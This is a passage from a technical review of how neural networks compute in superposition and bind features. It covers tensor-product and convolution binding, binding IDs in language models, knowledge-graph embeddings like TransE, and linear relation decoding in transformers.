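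Suppose each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.005, and 20 features are active. If both features in a pair are active, the average is about 1.09, with the extra 0.09 coming from the other active features. If only one is active, the average is about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 can separate the two cases. About one neuron in 40,000 connects to both features. A layer with 4 million neurons would therefore have about 100 shared neurons for every pair, even though there are far more pairs than neurons.

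Hänni and colleagues prove that, for n input features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as (log n)⁸ if each feature has its own neuron, and roughly as √n if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for real networks. Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable random one-layer networks already make all pairwise ANDs readable. Finding "French and formal" with a probe in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it.

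### The limit set by the number of weights

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies a stricter task, in which the outputs must also be in superposition, in a layer of only d neurons, so that the next layer can use them. It proves that a network can compute at most order d²/log d features under this constraint.

Adler and Shavit's proof counts the information in the weights. Suppose one network design must be able to compute q different AND features in any order, with only the weights changing. Each of the q! possible orders requires different weights, and distinguishing between them takes about q·log₂ q bits. A fixed number of d × d weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, can hold only order d² bits, so q·log q cannot exceed order d². To cover networks that make mistakes on some inputs, they count only tasks that differ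 on so many inputs that the same weights cannot serve for two of them.

In the example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds about 268 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 12 million outputs. A similar limit applies if the layer only moves features to new directions without computing anything from them. A layer can hold exponentially many features, but it does not have enough weights to treat each one individually.

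The bound applies to a design that must handle every task in the family. A particular task may need far fewer weights, so the bound does not contradict the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which always computes the same complete list of pairs. The bound also assumes a fixed number of layers, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that it may overstate the limit when the order of the outputs does not matter.

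Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, computing q AND features exactly with order √q·log q neurons. For features that contribute to only a few outputs, the network assigns each output a small random group of neurons. It sends both input features to that group, where each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Averaging over the group weakens interference from overlapping groups, and a threshold removes what remains. The outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up over many layers. In a later study with Alistarh, they found the same pattern in small trained networks.

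The construction needs many more neurons when many features are active. Its main version allows only two active features at once, and allowing k multiplies the number of neurons by order k·2ᵏ·log n. For 20 active features, the 2ᵏ factor alone is about a million.

### Reading every AND from one vector

Li and colleagues ask how wide an activation vector must be if a separate unit reads each AND directly from it. They count only the vector's width, so there can be as many units as pairs of features. As in the example, the feature directions and the active features are random. Each unit adds the readings of two features, which should give 0, 1 or 2, and compares the sum with a threshold.

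With the threshold at 1.5, all outputs are correct with high probability if d is above about

4k·(√(2·log k) + √(2·log(n − k)))².

This is about 4,700 dimensions in the example. The best threshold for a layer of this size, about 1.6, lowers the requirement to about 3,200. This threshold is above 1.5 because absent features greatly outnumber active ones, so their largest false readings exceed the largest errors in the readings of active features. The formulas are for large k, so these numbers are only rough estimates at k = 20.

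If the expected number of errors must be close to zero, the requirement rises to about 5,400 dimensions with a threshold of 1.5 and 3,400 with the best threshold. The two criteria require different numbers of dimensions because the units share readings. An unusually high reading for one active feature can cause errors in its ANDs with a huge number of absent features. Errors then come in rare bursts that raise the expected number without making errors common. In one simulated setting with 1,024 active features, all 4,096 runs were free of errors, although the expected number of errors per run was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

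Li and colleagues plot the interference in a unit's two readings as a point in a plane. If the points were independent, the most extreme ones would lie around the edge of a disc, or the surface of a ball when each unit reads more than two features. Because the units share readings, the points instead form a grid in a rectangular box, which lies inside the ball and can require less room.

Reading only the individual features would take about 1,200 dimensions in the same setting. A network could therefore use a narrower vector by first recovering the features and then combining them, but it would need a unit for each recovered feature. If someone can choose which features are active in order to cause errors, reading every AND directly again requires a width of order k²·log n when k is small compared with n.

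### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about whether it does in small networks. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rarely active features. A network that gave each neuron one feature could handle only 50 of them. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

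Bhagat and colleagues (2026) offered another explanation. The network had a connection that carried the inputs around the neurons through fixed random directions. Because these directions overlapped, the task was equivalent to computing the 100 ReLUs plus a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the network lost its advantage, even if they started from a network trained with the mixture and trained it further without it. The advantage was greatest with moderate mixing. Removing the mixture tests the original claim directly, although their curves come from single training runs and they did not fully explain how the network used the mixture.

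Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, raises a more general problem. When a toy model's hidden layer is smaller than its input, researchers cannot easily distinguish computation in superposition from other ways of compressing a task into a few neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the extra connection and changed the loss. The network computed only half of the 100 functions when trained with the usual squared error, but it computed all of them approximately when the loss used the fourth power of the error. The fourth power favours approximating every function because it penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. For example, one error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers total 1 and 0.25 respectively.

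In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computed through shared neurons, although its outputs averaged only about 81% of the correct strength.

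Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks trained on one family of tasks. With squared error, no linear rule could reliably detect every feature, even when only one was active at a time. With the error raised to the fourth power, linear rules could reliably detect features in the 400-dimensional networks when up to ten were active. The original toy model stores features in superposition even when trained with squared error, so evidence of shared storage does not establish that a network also computes with shared neurons. Neither set of experiments tested the loss used to train language models, which is based on the probability they give to the correct next token.

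## Can one vector record which feature belongs to which object?

The previous limits concern which features are active. To represent a scene or a sentence, a network must also record which features go together, such as which of two objects is red. Researchers call this binding. Adding feature vectors is the simplest way to combine them, but it loses this information.

### The superposition catastrophe

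Suppose "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" each have their own direction. A red square next to a blue circle gives the activation vector

(red + square) + (blue + circle),

while a blue square next to a red circle gives

(blue + square) + (red + circle).

The two sums contain the same four vectors, so they are equal, and no decoder can tell the scenes apart. Extra dimensions reduce interference, but they cannot distinguish the scenes, because the sums are equal whatever directions the features have.

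In *The correlation theory of brain function*, the neuroscientist von der Malsburg (1981) argued that conventional brain theory faced several difficulties because it could describe which cells were active, but not which of them represented parts of the same object. He later called this problem the superposition catastrophe.

*Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, a review by von der Malsburg, illustrates this problem with an example from Frank Rosenblatt. One neuron responds to a triangle anywhere in the visual field, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. A triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half activate all four neurons, so the output neuron fires even though the square is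 in the lower half. People make similar mistakes when they see a scene too briefly.

A network could avoid the problem by giving every combination its own neuron or direction. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 100 of them, but five properties with ten values each need 100,000. Von der Malsburg objects that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons, and proposes using timing instead. Neurons that represent the same object fire together, and neurons for another object fire a fraction of a second later, so the two objects' features never mix. Because the groups have to take turns, only a limited number fit into a normal reaction time. He suggests that the brain may use timing mainly in unfamiliar situations and build faster, fixed circuits for combinations that prove useful.

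### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) presents a solution that needs no timing. The method separates a structure into roles, such as "biter" and "bitten", and fillers, such as "dog" and "cat". To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every coordinate of the filler's vector by every coordinate of the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written ⊗. The network then adds the tensor products for all the filler-role pairs.

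Take dog = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), biter = (1, 1) and bitten = (1, −1). Adding the four vectors gives (3, 1) for both "dog bites cat" and "cat bites dog". The tensor products give two different 2 × 2 matrices, with one row for each filler coordinate and one column for each role coordinate:

| Sentence | Sum of products | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites cat | dog ⊗ biter + cat ⊗ bitten | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
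| Cat bites dog | cat ⊗ biter + dog ⊗ bitten | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

To find who did the biting in the first sentence, we take the dot product of each row with the "biter" vector, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing both results by 2, the squared length of the "biter" vector, gives (1, 0), which is "dog". The same steps with the "bitten" vector give (0, 1), which is "cat".

This works because the two role vectors are orthogonal. Smolensky's earlier *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* explains that if each role has one filler, exact recovery only requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are independent but not orthogonal, each role needs a separate unbinding vector orthogonal to all the other roles, just as features with overlapping write directions need separate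 read directions. If there are more roles than coordinates in each role vector, the roles can't all be independent, and the fillers interfere.

A 2 × 2 matrix is simply an activation vector with four coordinates written as a square, so binding amounts to giving each filler–role combination its own direction. The overlap between two of these directions is the product of the separate overlaps:

(f₁ ⊗ r₁)·(f₂ ⊗ r₂) = (f₁·f₂)(r₁·r₂).

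"Dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" are therefore orthogonal whenever the two roles are, even though they share a filler. If the fillers "dog" and "wolf" have an overlap of 0.8, they still overlap by 0.8 when each is bound to the same role of length 1. So a network can apply what it has learned about biting dogs to biting wolves, which it could not do if each combination had its own unrelated neuron.

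The drawback is the product's size, which multiplies with each level of nesting. A filler and a role with 1,000 coordinates each give a product with a million. In "hunger caused the dog to bite the cat", the whole biting event fills a role in another relation, and multiplying by another 1,000-coordinate role would give a billion coordinates.

### Keeping the width fixed

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, avoids this growth by compressing the matrix back to the width of the original vectors. The operation, called circular convolution, adds up the matrix entries along its diagonals. If the role is c and the filler is x, coordinate j of the result is

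c₀xⱼ + c₁xⱼ₋₁ + c₂xⱼ₋₂ + …,

where the positions wrap around at the ends. In other words, the result is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the filler.

For example, let dog = (1, 0, 0) and cat = (0, 1, 0). The role biter = (1, 0, 0) leaves a filler where it is, and bitten = (0, 1, 0) moves it one place to the right. "Dog bites cat" becomes (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1), while "cat bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (0, 2, 0). Moving (1, 0, 1) one place back to find who was bitten in the first sentence gives (0, 1, 1), which is cat plus (0, 0, 1), a leftover from dog.

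Plate's role vectors have hundreds or thousands of random coordinates, so binding a filler to a role produces a weighted sum of many shifted copies of the filler. Unbinding convolves the sum of all the bound pairs with a rearranged version of the role vector. This approximately recovers the correct filler because a long random vector has almost no overlap with shifted copies of itself. The filler comes back at about full strength, and everything else looks like noise. A second memory of all known item vectors then replaces the noisy result with the closest match.

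This clean-up step lets one vector with 512 coordinates store several pairs of vectors of the same size. The sum needs only enough information to identify each item, not to reproduce its coordinates. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the six items in three pairs take about 60 bits. Plate says that 512 coordinates can easily hold this much, but acknowledges that this is an inefficient use of them.

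Random error limits how many pairs one vector can hold. For a rough estimate, suppose the sum contains m pairs, and the vectors have d random coordinates and a length of about 1. After unbinding, the result has a dot product of about 1 with the correct item and about 0 with every other item, each with a random error of about √(m/d). With 512 coordinates and 1,024 known items, the closest match is wrong about 0.015% of the time for ten pairs, 4% for twenty and 38% for forty. Plate's approximate unbinding adds some more noise. As with unbound features, the error depends on the ratio of m to d, so a vector twice as wide can hold twice as many pairs at the same error rate.

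*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) gives a general theory of this noise for networks that store sequences. At each step, such a network rotates its activation vector by multiplying it by a fixed orthogonal matrix, then adds a random vector for the new symbol. The number of rotations a symbol has undergone records its position. The onion code in small recurrent networks records position by scale instead. Reading the symbol that arrived three steps ago involves undoing three rotations and finding the closest match. The theory covers this readout and a linear one for continuous values. In both cases, noise from the other stored items limits accuracy.

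A network that processes an endless stream of inputs must forget old ones, or the noise will keep growing. Frady and colleagues found that shrinking the network's old contents at every step works about as well as using neurons whose activations level off, as long as both methods forget at the same rate.

Structures can also be nested, because the vector for "Mark ate the fish" has the same number of coordinates as the vector for "Mark" and so can fill a role in "hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". But circular convolution gives the same result whichever order its inputs are in, so the agent of an object can be confused with the object of an agent when an event contains another of the same type. Plate mentions variants that avoid this, and recommends the method for small, cohesive structures, not for long lists.

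### When a sum contains several relations

Binding fillers to roles records who did what in one event. With two events of the same kind, the catastrophe returns one level up. The sum for "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Wendy" is

John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved + Tom ⊗ lover + Wendy ⊗ loved,

which is also the sum for "John loves Wendy" and "Tom loves Mary". The vector shows that John and Tom love someone and that Mary and Wendy are loved, but not who loves whom.

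Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, make this objection with addition. If one memory contains the role–filler pairs for 2 + 3 = 5, 4 + 5 = 9 and every other sum, each number ends up in each role, and asking for the sum of 2 and 3 has no definite answer. They propose multiplying the relation and all its arguments together:

loves ⊗ John ⊗ Mary + loves ⊗ Tom ⊗ Wendy.

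Unbinding with "loves" and "John" now gives "Mary", because the vector for "Tom" is orthogonal to the one for "John". Many facts can share the same coordinates this way, but the number of coordinates needed grows exponentially with the number of arguments. If each vector has 10 coordinates, a relation with two arguments needs 10³ = 1,000, and a relation with four needs 10⁵ = 100,000.

Another remedy is to give each event its own label and bind all its parts to that label. Halford and colleagues consider it implausible that people have a separate label for every addition fact they know. They also point out that the label adds another factor to the product, which removes some of the savings. Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts describe a simulation by Plate as a counterexample to the claim that role–filler codes can't retrieve one part of a relation from the rest. The simulation used a clean-up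 memory of several thousand 512-coordinate vectors. Such a memory can keep each fact as a separate vector and find the one that best matches a partial description. This answers the claim about retrieval, but the ambiguity remains once a network has added all the facts into one vector.

### How many related variables can people process at once?

Halford and colleagues use this steep resource requirement to explain a limit in human thinking. They argue that difficulty depends less on how many items a person must remember than on how many variables the person must relate at once. For example, someone's choice of restaurant might depend on how much money they have. The effect of money might depend on how important the occasion is, and that dependence might change with hunger. Money, importance, hunger and restaurant then form a four-variable relation, and considering them two at a time would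 miss part of it.

Halford and colleagues put the limit for adults at about one relation between four variables, with some variation between people. Their evidence includes studies of memory and visual search in which people handled roughly three to five items at once. They also cite a survey of 30 academics and graduate students experienced in interpreting statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. Ten said the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence was two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction relates three factors to an outcome, so it involves four variables.

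This evidence is indirect. Remembering four items is different from relating them, as Halford and colleagues argue when they separate storage from processing. The survey also measured people's opinions of their own ability rather than testing it.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the ability directly in *How many variables can humans process?* Thirty academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science looked at bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics and chose the wording that correctly described the interaction. Every variable had two values. To separate complexity from the amount of material, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two two-way interactions, using eight bars in both cases. They likewise compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions.

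Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on a five-way interaction was at chance. Confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland (2005). The researchers concluded that people can handle about four variables at most. The earlier count includes the outcome as a variable, so it would give a four-way interaction five. The counts may differ because the wording of the problems encouraged people to merge the outcome and the first factor into a single preference, such as one for fresh cakes over frozen ones.

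Merging variables in this way, which psychologists call chunking, makes it hard to test any exact limit on how many a person can relate at once. Someone who treats velocity as a single quantity can relate it to other variables without thinking about distance and time, but must consider those two separately to see how velocity changes when both change. People can also split a problem into steps and solve them in turn. An expert who manages six variables might therefore be relating only three or four units at a time. Testing people on new data makes them less likely to have ready-made chunks, but the limit still depends on what counts as one variable.

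The limit can also come from timing instead of the size of a tensor product. In a model by the psychologists John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, the units for a role fire at the same time as the units for its filler. For "John loves Mary", "lover" and "John" fire together, and "loved" and "Mary" fire together at a different moment. "John kisses Mary" can use the same two moments, because John and Mary fill matching roles. According to Halford and colleagues, the main limit in models of this kind is the number of distinct moments, not the amount of information in each.

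The two kinds of model are closely related. One can write the activity of such a network as a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment. This matrix is a tensor product whose role vectors are patterns in time. Halford and colleagues cite Tesar and Smolensky, who make this connection formally.

But the models differ in what should be hard. With vectors of 10 coordinates, Halford and colleagues' scheme needs 100,000 coordinates for one relation between four things and at most 2,000 for two separate relations between two things each. In the timing scheme, both cases need four moments if all four things are different. The 2005 experiment does not clearly favour either scheme. One four-way interaction was harder than two three-way problems with the same total number of bars, which fits Halford and colleagues' scheme, but people could solve the three-way problems one after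 the other, so they never had to keep all the pairs active at once.

Timing alone is also ambiguous when two events are of the same kind. If "lover" fires with John at one moment and with Tom at another, the timing does not determine which of them loves Mary. Hummel and Holyoak's model also has units that represent whole propositions, so its ability to reason about relations does not come from synchrony alone.

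### How language models keep pairs apart

A language model faces the binding problem whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where each person lives. They proposed that the model adds a matching label, which they call a binding ID, to the activation vectors of each pair:

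- at "Alice": Alice + first name label
- at "France": France + first country label
- at "Bob": Bob + second name label
- at "Thailand": Thailand + second country label

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

They estimated the difference between the two country labels by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the labels in LLaMA-30B while leaving the countries in place. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the name labels had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels should restore the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. This is strong causal evidence, because it is hard to explain how general damage to the activations could produce the result of the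 double swap.

The labels also worked outside the task that produced them. In a version with three pairs, labels taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random vectors gave 31%, close to chance. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism instead of these labels.

Binding by addition works because a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for every token, and its attention mechanism can compare them. The labels mark which vectors belong together, so no single vector has to record all the pairs. If the model instead added all four labelled vectors together, the sum would be the same whether Alice went with France or with Thailand.

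Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model had trouble distinguishing labels that were close together in activation space. Their texts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models need more than a record of order. They studied nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and tested two of them on ten tasks and the other seven on two tasks.

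Their main experiment separates three ways of finding an answer. Suppose the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activation vector at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model would retrieve its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

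| Mechanism | Content of the copied vector | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The position signal there no longer picked out a single group, while the lexical and reflexive signals each still did.

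The balance between the lexical signal and the reflexive pointer depended on word order. A transformer processes text from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" can't include information about tea. Models therefore relied mainly on the lexical signal when the answer came last in its group, and on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first.

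The reflexive pointer could have been the answer itself. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the second text's answer a word absent from the first, such as "cod". Copying the vector from before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", but copying it from one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore held something the model still had to look up in the text.

They then predicted the model's answers with a formula that sums a bell curve around the position and one sharp peak for each of the other two signals. On a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's, the formula scored 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B on one task. A version that used only position, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Leaving out the lexical signal lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group, but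 only to 0.94 when it came first.

The experiment shows that one activation vector can carry three kinds of reference at once, each of which affects the answer. Because the researchers replaced the whole vector, the experiment does not show whether the references have separate directions. The vector contains ways of finding one entry in the list, but the list itself remains spread over the vectors of earlier tokens.

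When the researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal lost influence. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal nearly vanished for most of the first half of the list. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

### Scenes with several objects

The original version of the problem concerns images, where a model must match colours, shapes and places without the help of word order. Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, attributed surprising failures of models at the time, such as miscounting objects, to the binding problem.

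Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use an object's location as a label that does not depend on what the object is, much as language models use binding IDs. They traced binding errors directly to failures of this labelling. The models therefore have a way to bind features, but it sometimes fails.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) says that vision and vision-language models are still markedly worse than the brain at binding, and that their accuracy drops noticeably when scenes are cluttered or objects share features. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

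The paper introduces a way to measure how much binding information a probe can extract from a model's activations, and applies it to vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. Comparing the two kinds of vector matters because the patch vectors can keep objects apart by location, as a language model's tokens do, while the summary vector has to record every pairing of feature and object by itself.

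## How many relations can one embedding or one relation vector serve?

Binding records which things are connected in a particular text or image. A network also needs general knowledge, such as the capital of each country. Storing the relation "is the capital of" once and using it for every country would save room. Each country's vector would then have to serve many relations, since a country also has a currency, a language and a largest city.

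### One translation for each relation

Knowledge graphs store facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (France, capital, Paris). In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed a method called TransE, which learns an embedding, or vector, for each entity and one more vector for each relation. Whenever a triple is true, its vectors should satisfy

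h + r ≈ t.

In training, the method makes a false triple by replacing the head or tail of a true one with a random entity, then adjusts the vectors until the true triple fits better by a set margin.

The researchers tested TransE on 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations from the knowledge base Freebase. With 50 dimensions, it needed 0.81 million parameters and ranked the correct entity in the top ten for 47.1% of test questions. RESCAL, an earlier method that uses a whole matrix for each relation, needed 87.8 million parameters and reached 44.1%.

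Some relations must share a line in this scheme. If r leads from each year to the next, then 2r leads two years ahead and −r leads to the year before. One direction can serve all three relations because their vectors differ in length or sign.

TransE gives two entities the same vector if a symmetric relation links them. If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann, so both h + r = t and t + r = h must hold. Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and h = t. Every symmetric relation therefore gets the same zero vector, so TransE cannot distinguish "is married to" from "shares a border with", as *LineaRE* (2020) points out. Any relation that leads back to its starting point when repeated has the same problem. For example, seven steps of "the next day" lead from Monday to Monday, so 7r = 0 and again r = 0.

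Allowing small errors barely helps. If both equations hold to within ε, adding them shows that r has length at most ε, and subtracting them shows that h and t are at most ε apart.

One-to-many relations give different tails the same vector. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) gives the example of the United States, which has had both Barack Obama and George W. Bush as president. If h + r = t₁ and h + r = t₂, then t₁ = t₂, so the two men get the same vector although they differ in many other ways. The error spreads to other relations, because adding the vector for "was born in" to both men's vectors gives them the same birthplace. Many-to-one relations give the same vector to every head that shares a tail, since h = t − r.

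TransE can still score well because the test only asks for the right entity to be near h + r, not exactly there. But its formula also limits how the parts of a triple can interact. All entity vectors have length 1, so ranking tails by their straight-line distance from h + r is the same as ranking them by

h·t + r·t.

TransE's score has one term for how well the tail fits the head and another for how well the tail fits the relation, but no term that depends on the head, relation and tail together. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that TransE does poorly on a small dataset of kinship relations, where such three-way dependencies are crucial.

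### Rotations and projections

*RotatE* (2019) replaces the translation with a rotation. It groups an entity's coordinates into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle that depends on the relation. A half turn takes (2, 1) to (−2, −1), and a second half turn takes it back. Spouses can therefore have different vectors, and different symmetric relations can apply the half turn to different pairs of coordinates. A seventh of a turn would work for the days of the week. But a rotation takes each head to a single point, so the two presidents would still have the same vector.

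A method called TransH avoids this by ignoring part of each vector. Before translating, it removes the components of the head and tail along a direction that depends on the relation. If the third coordinate is removed for "president", (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −3) both become (1, 2, 0), so the two presidents are the same for this relation but different for others. Symmetric relations still have a translation of zero, but spouses' vectors need to match only in the part that remains.

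TransR uses a full matrix for each relation, which can ignore many directions at once. In 50 dimensions, each relation needs 2,500 numbers for the matrix and 50 for the translation, and *LineaRE* describes the method as too resource-intensive for large knowledge graphs. The matrix solves the one-to-many problem only because TransR applies it to the tail as well as the head. If a matrix W were applied only to the head h, and Wh had to equal the tail, all tails of the same head would again have the same embedding.

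### Linear maps in language models

Language models learn facts from text, and nothing in their training requires them to store a relation as a vector or matrix. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices anyway, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors. They took the activation vector s at the last token of a subject, such as "Miles Davis", and approximated the rest of the model's computation by

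o ≈ βWs + b,

where o is the final vector from which the model predicts its next token. The matrix W measures how small changes in s change o, averaged over eight example subjects. The constant vector b is the same for all subjects, and the number β makes up for W underestimating the size of the changes.

They fitted a separate map for each of 47 relations and measured its faithfulness, which is how often it gave the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on a majority of subjects, but it failed almost completely on others. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried scored above 6%, although GPT-J could name 69 of the executives. A translation alone, o ≈ s + b, did worse than the full map, so TransE's formula does not describe what the model does.

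The maps also work for editing. Inverting the "plays the instrument" map shows how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Across relations, the success of such edits correlated with the maps' faithfulness at 0.84.

In another test, the researchers misled the model by stating a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence. The model's top answer was correct on 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Applying the relation's map to the vector at the subject's last mention gave the correct answer on 54%. The subject's vector can therefore hold a correct answer that the model does not give.

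*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that one vector can hold answers for many relations, using a small transformer trained on artificial facts. Each subject's vector held its attributes for all relations in superposition, and a separate linear map for each relation could read out that relation's attribute almost perfectly. A later part of the network selected the attribute needed to answer the question. When the researchers replaced all the facts and built new subject vectors to match, this part still achieved substantial accuracy without retraining, because it had learned a general way to select attributes and the facts were stored in the subject vectors.

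### One map for several relations

If each relation had its own map, the map for one relation should be useless for another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation. On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one.

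They then built a set of 79 relations with more overlap in meaning. Three of these relations link a personal characteristic, a university degree or an occupation to the gender associated with it. Their maps were interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 whichever map was applied to whichever relation, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, though both scored only about 0.3. Relations whose answer is a country formed another group. Maps scored zero on relations from groups that had no property in common with their own. The researchers conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as "the country connected with this", rather than a specific relation. They found the same groups in two other models.

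Some of the overlap is unrelated to meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the basic adjective.

The maps also compress well. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million parameters. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a shared structure that shortens the subject vector, combines it with a short list of numbers for the relation, and expands the result into an answer vector. With 50 numbers each for the shortened subject and answer and eight for the relation, the structure has about 462,000 parameters, and every relation's matrix is a weighted sum of the same eight matrices. Structures with fewer than a million parameters recovered the answers better than separate compressed matrices trained in the same way.

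Much of this success is on facts used in training. For new subjects in the larger set, the average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the relation's most common answer. Except in arithmetic, the structure could produce maps for new relations only when they were nearly the same as relations in the training set. After training on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", it scored 0.96 on arithmetic relations it had not seen.

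The cross-tests do not show how a model separates relations that share a property. Most foods are associated with one country, so a map that extracts "the country" gives the right answer whatever the exact relation. A country whose capital is not its largest city is a harder case, because both answers are cities and the model must output the right one.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested 22 such countries in the model OLMo-3-7B. They split each map into its constant b and its subject term βWs, then swapped the subject terms between the two relations. The capital map produced 12 correct answers with either subject term. The largest-city map produced 12 with its own term and 8 with the capital map's. The constants alone produced none. So the subject terms were largely interchangeable, and the constant determined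 whether the map produced a capital or a largest city.

This resembles the two-part score in TransE. The model scores each possible answer by its dot product with the final vector, so each score is the sum of a term for the subject and a constant for the relation. Suppose the subject term for Australia adds 2 to Canberra, 3 to Sydney and 0 to Paris. If the constants for capitals add 2, 0 and 2, the totals are 4, 3 and 2, and Canberra scores highest. If the constants for largest cities add 0, 2 and 2, Sydney scores highest with 5. One matrix can then serve both relations, with only a different vector added for each. The evidence comes from two pairs of closely related relations, one linking countries to their capitals and largest cities, and the other linking athletes to their sports and positions.

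### Why some relations are easier to read

Rohweder and colleagues also found that they could predict, without using a relation, how well its map would work. They built a similar linear readout from the neutral prompt "… is known for" and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the maps' faithfulness, which ranged from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. On this account, a relation is easy to read linearly when its answer is among the model's strongest associations with the subject.

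The prediction fails when there are few possible answers. A map can identify the gender of a name, although no name is "known for" its gender, because there are only two options. The score for universities is also inflated, because it counts only the first token and the model's answer for 54 of 91 people began with "University".

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used a different probe and found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. A single figure for the share of "linear" relations therefore describes one model and one wording of each relation.

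### Can one vector per document serve every search?

Many search systems store one vector for each document, turn each query into a vector, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. A query can have several correct answers with different vectors, because those answers only need to score higher than the other documents. But the arrangement of the document vectors limits which sets of documents can score highest.

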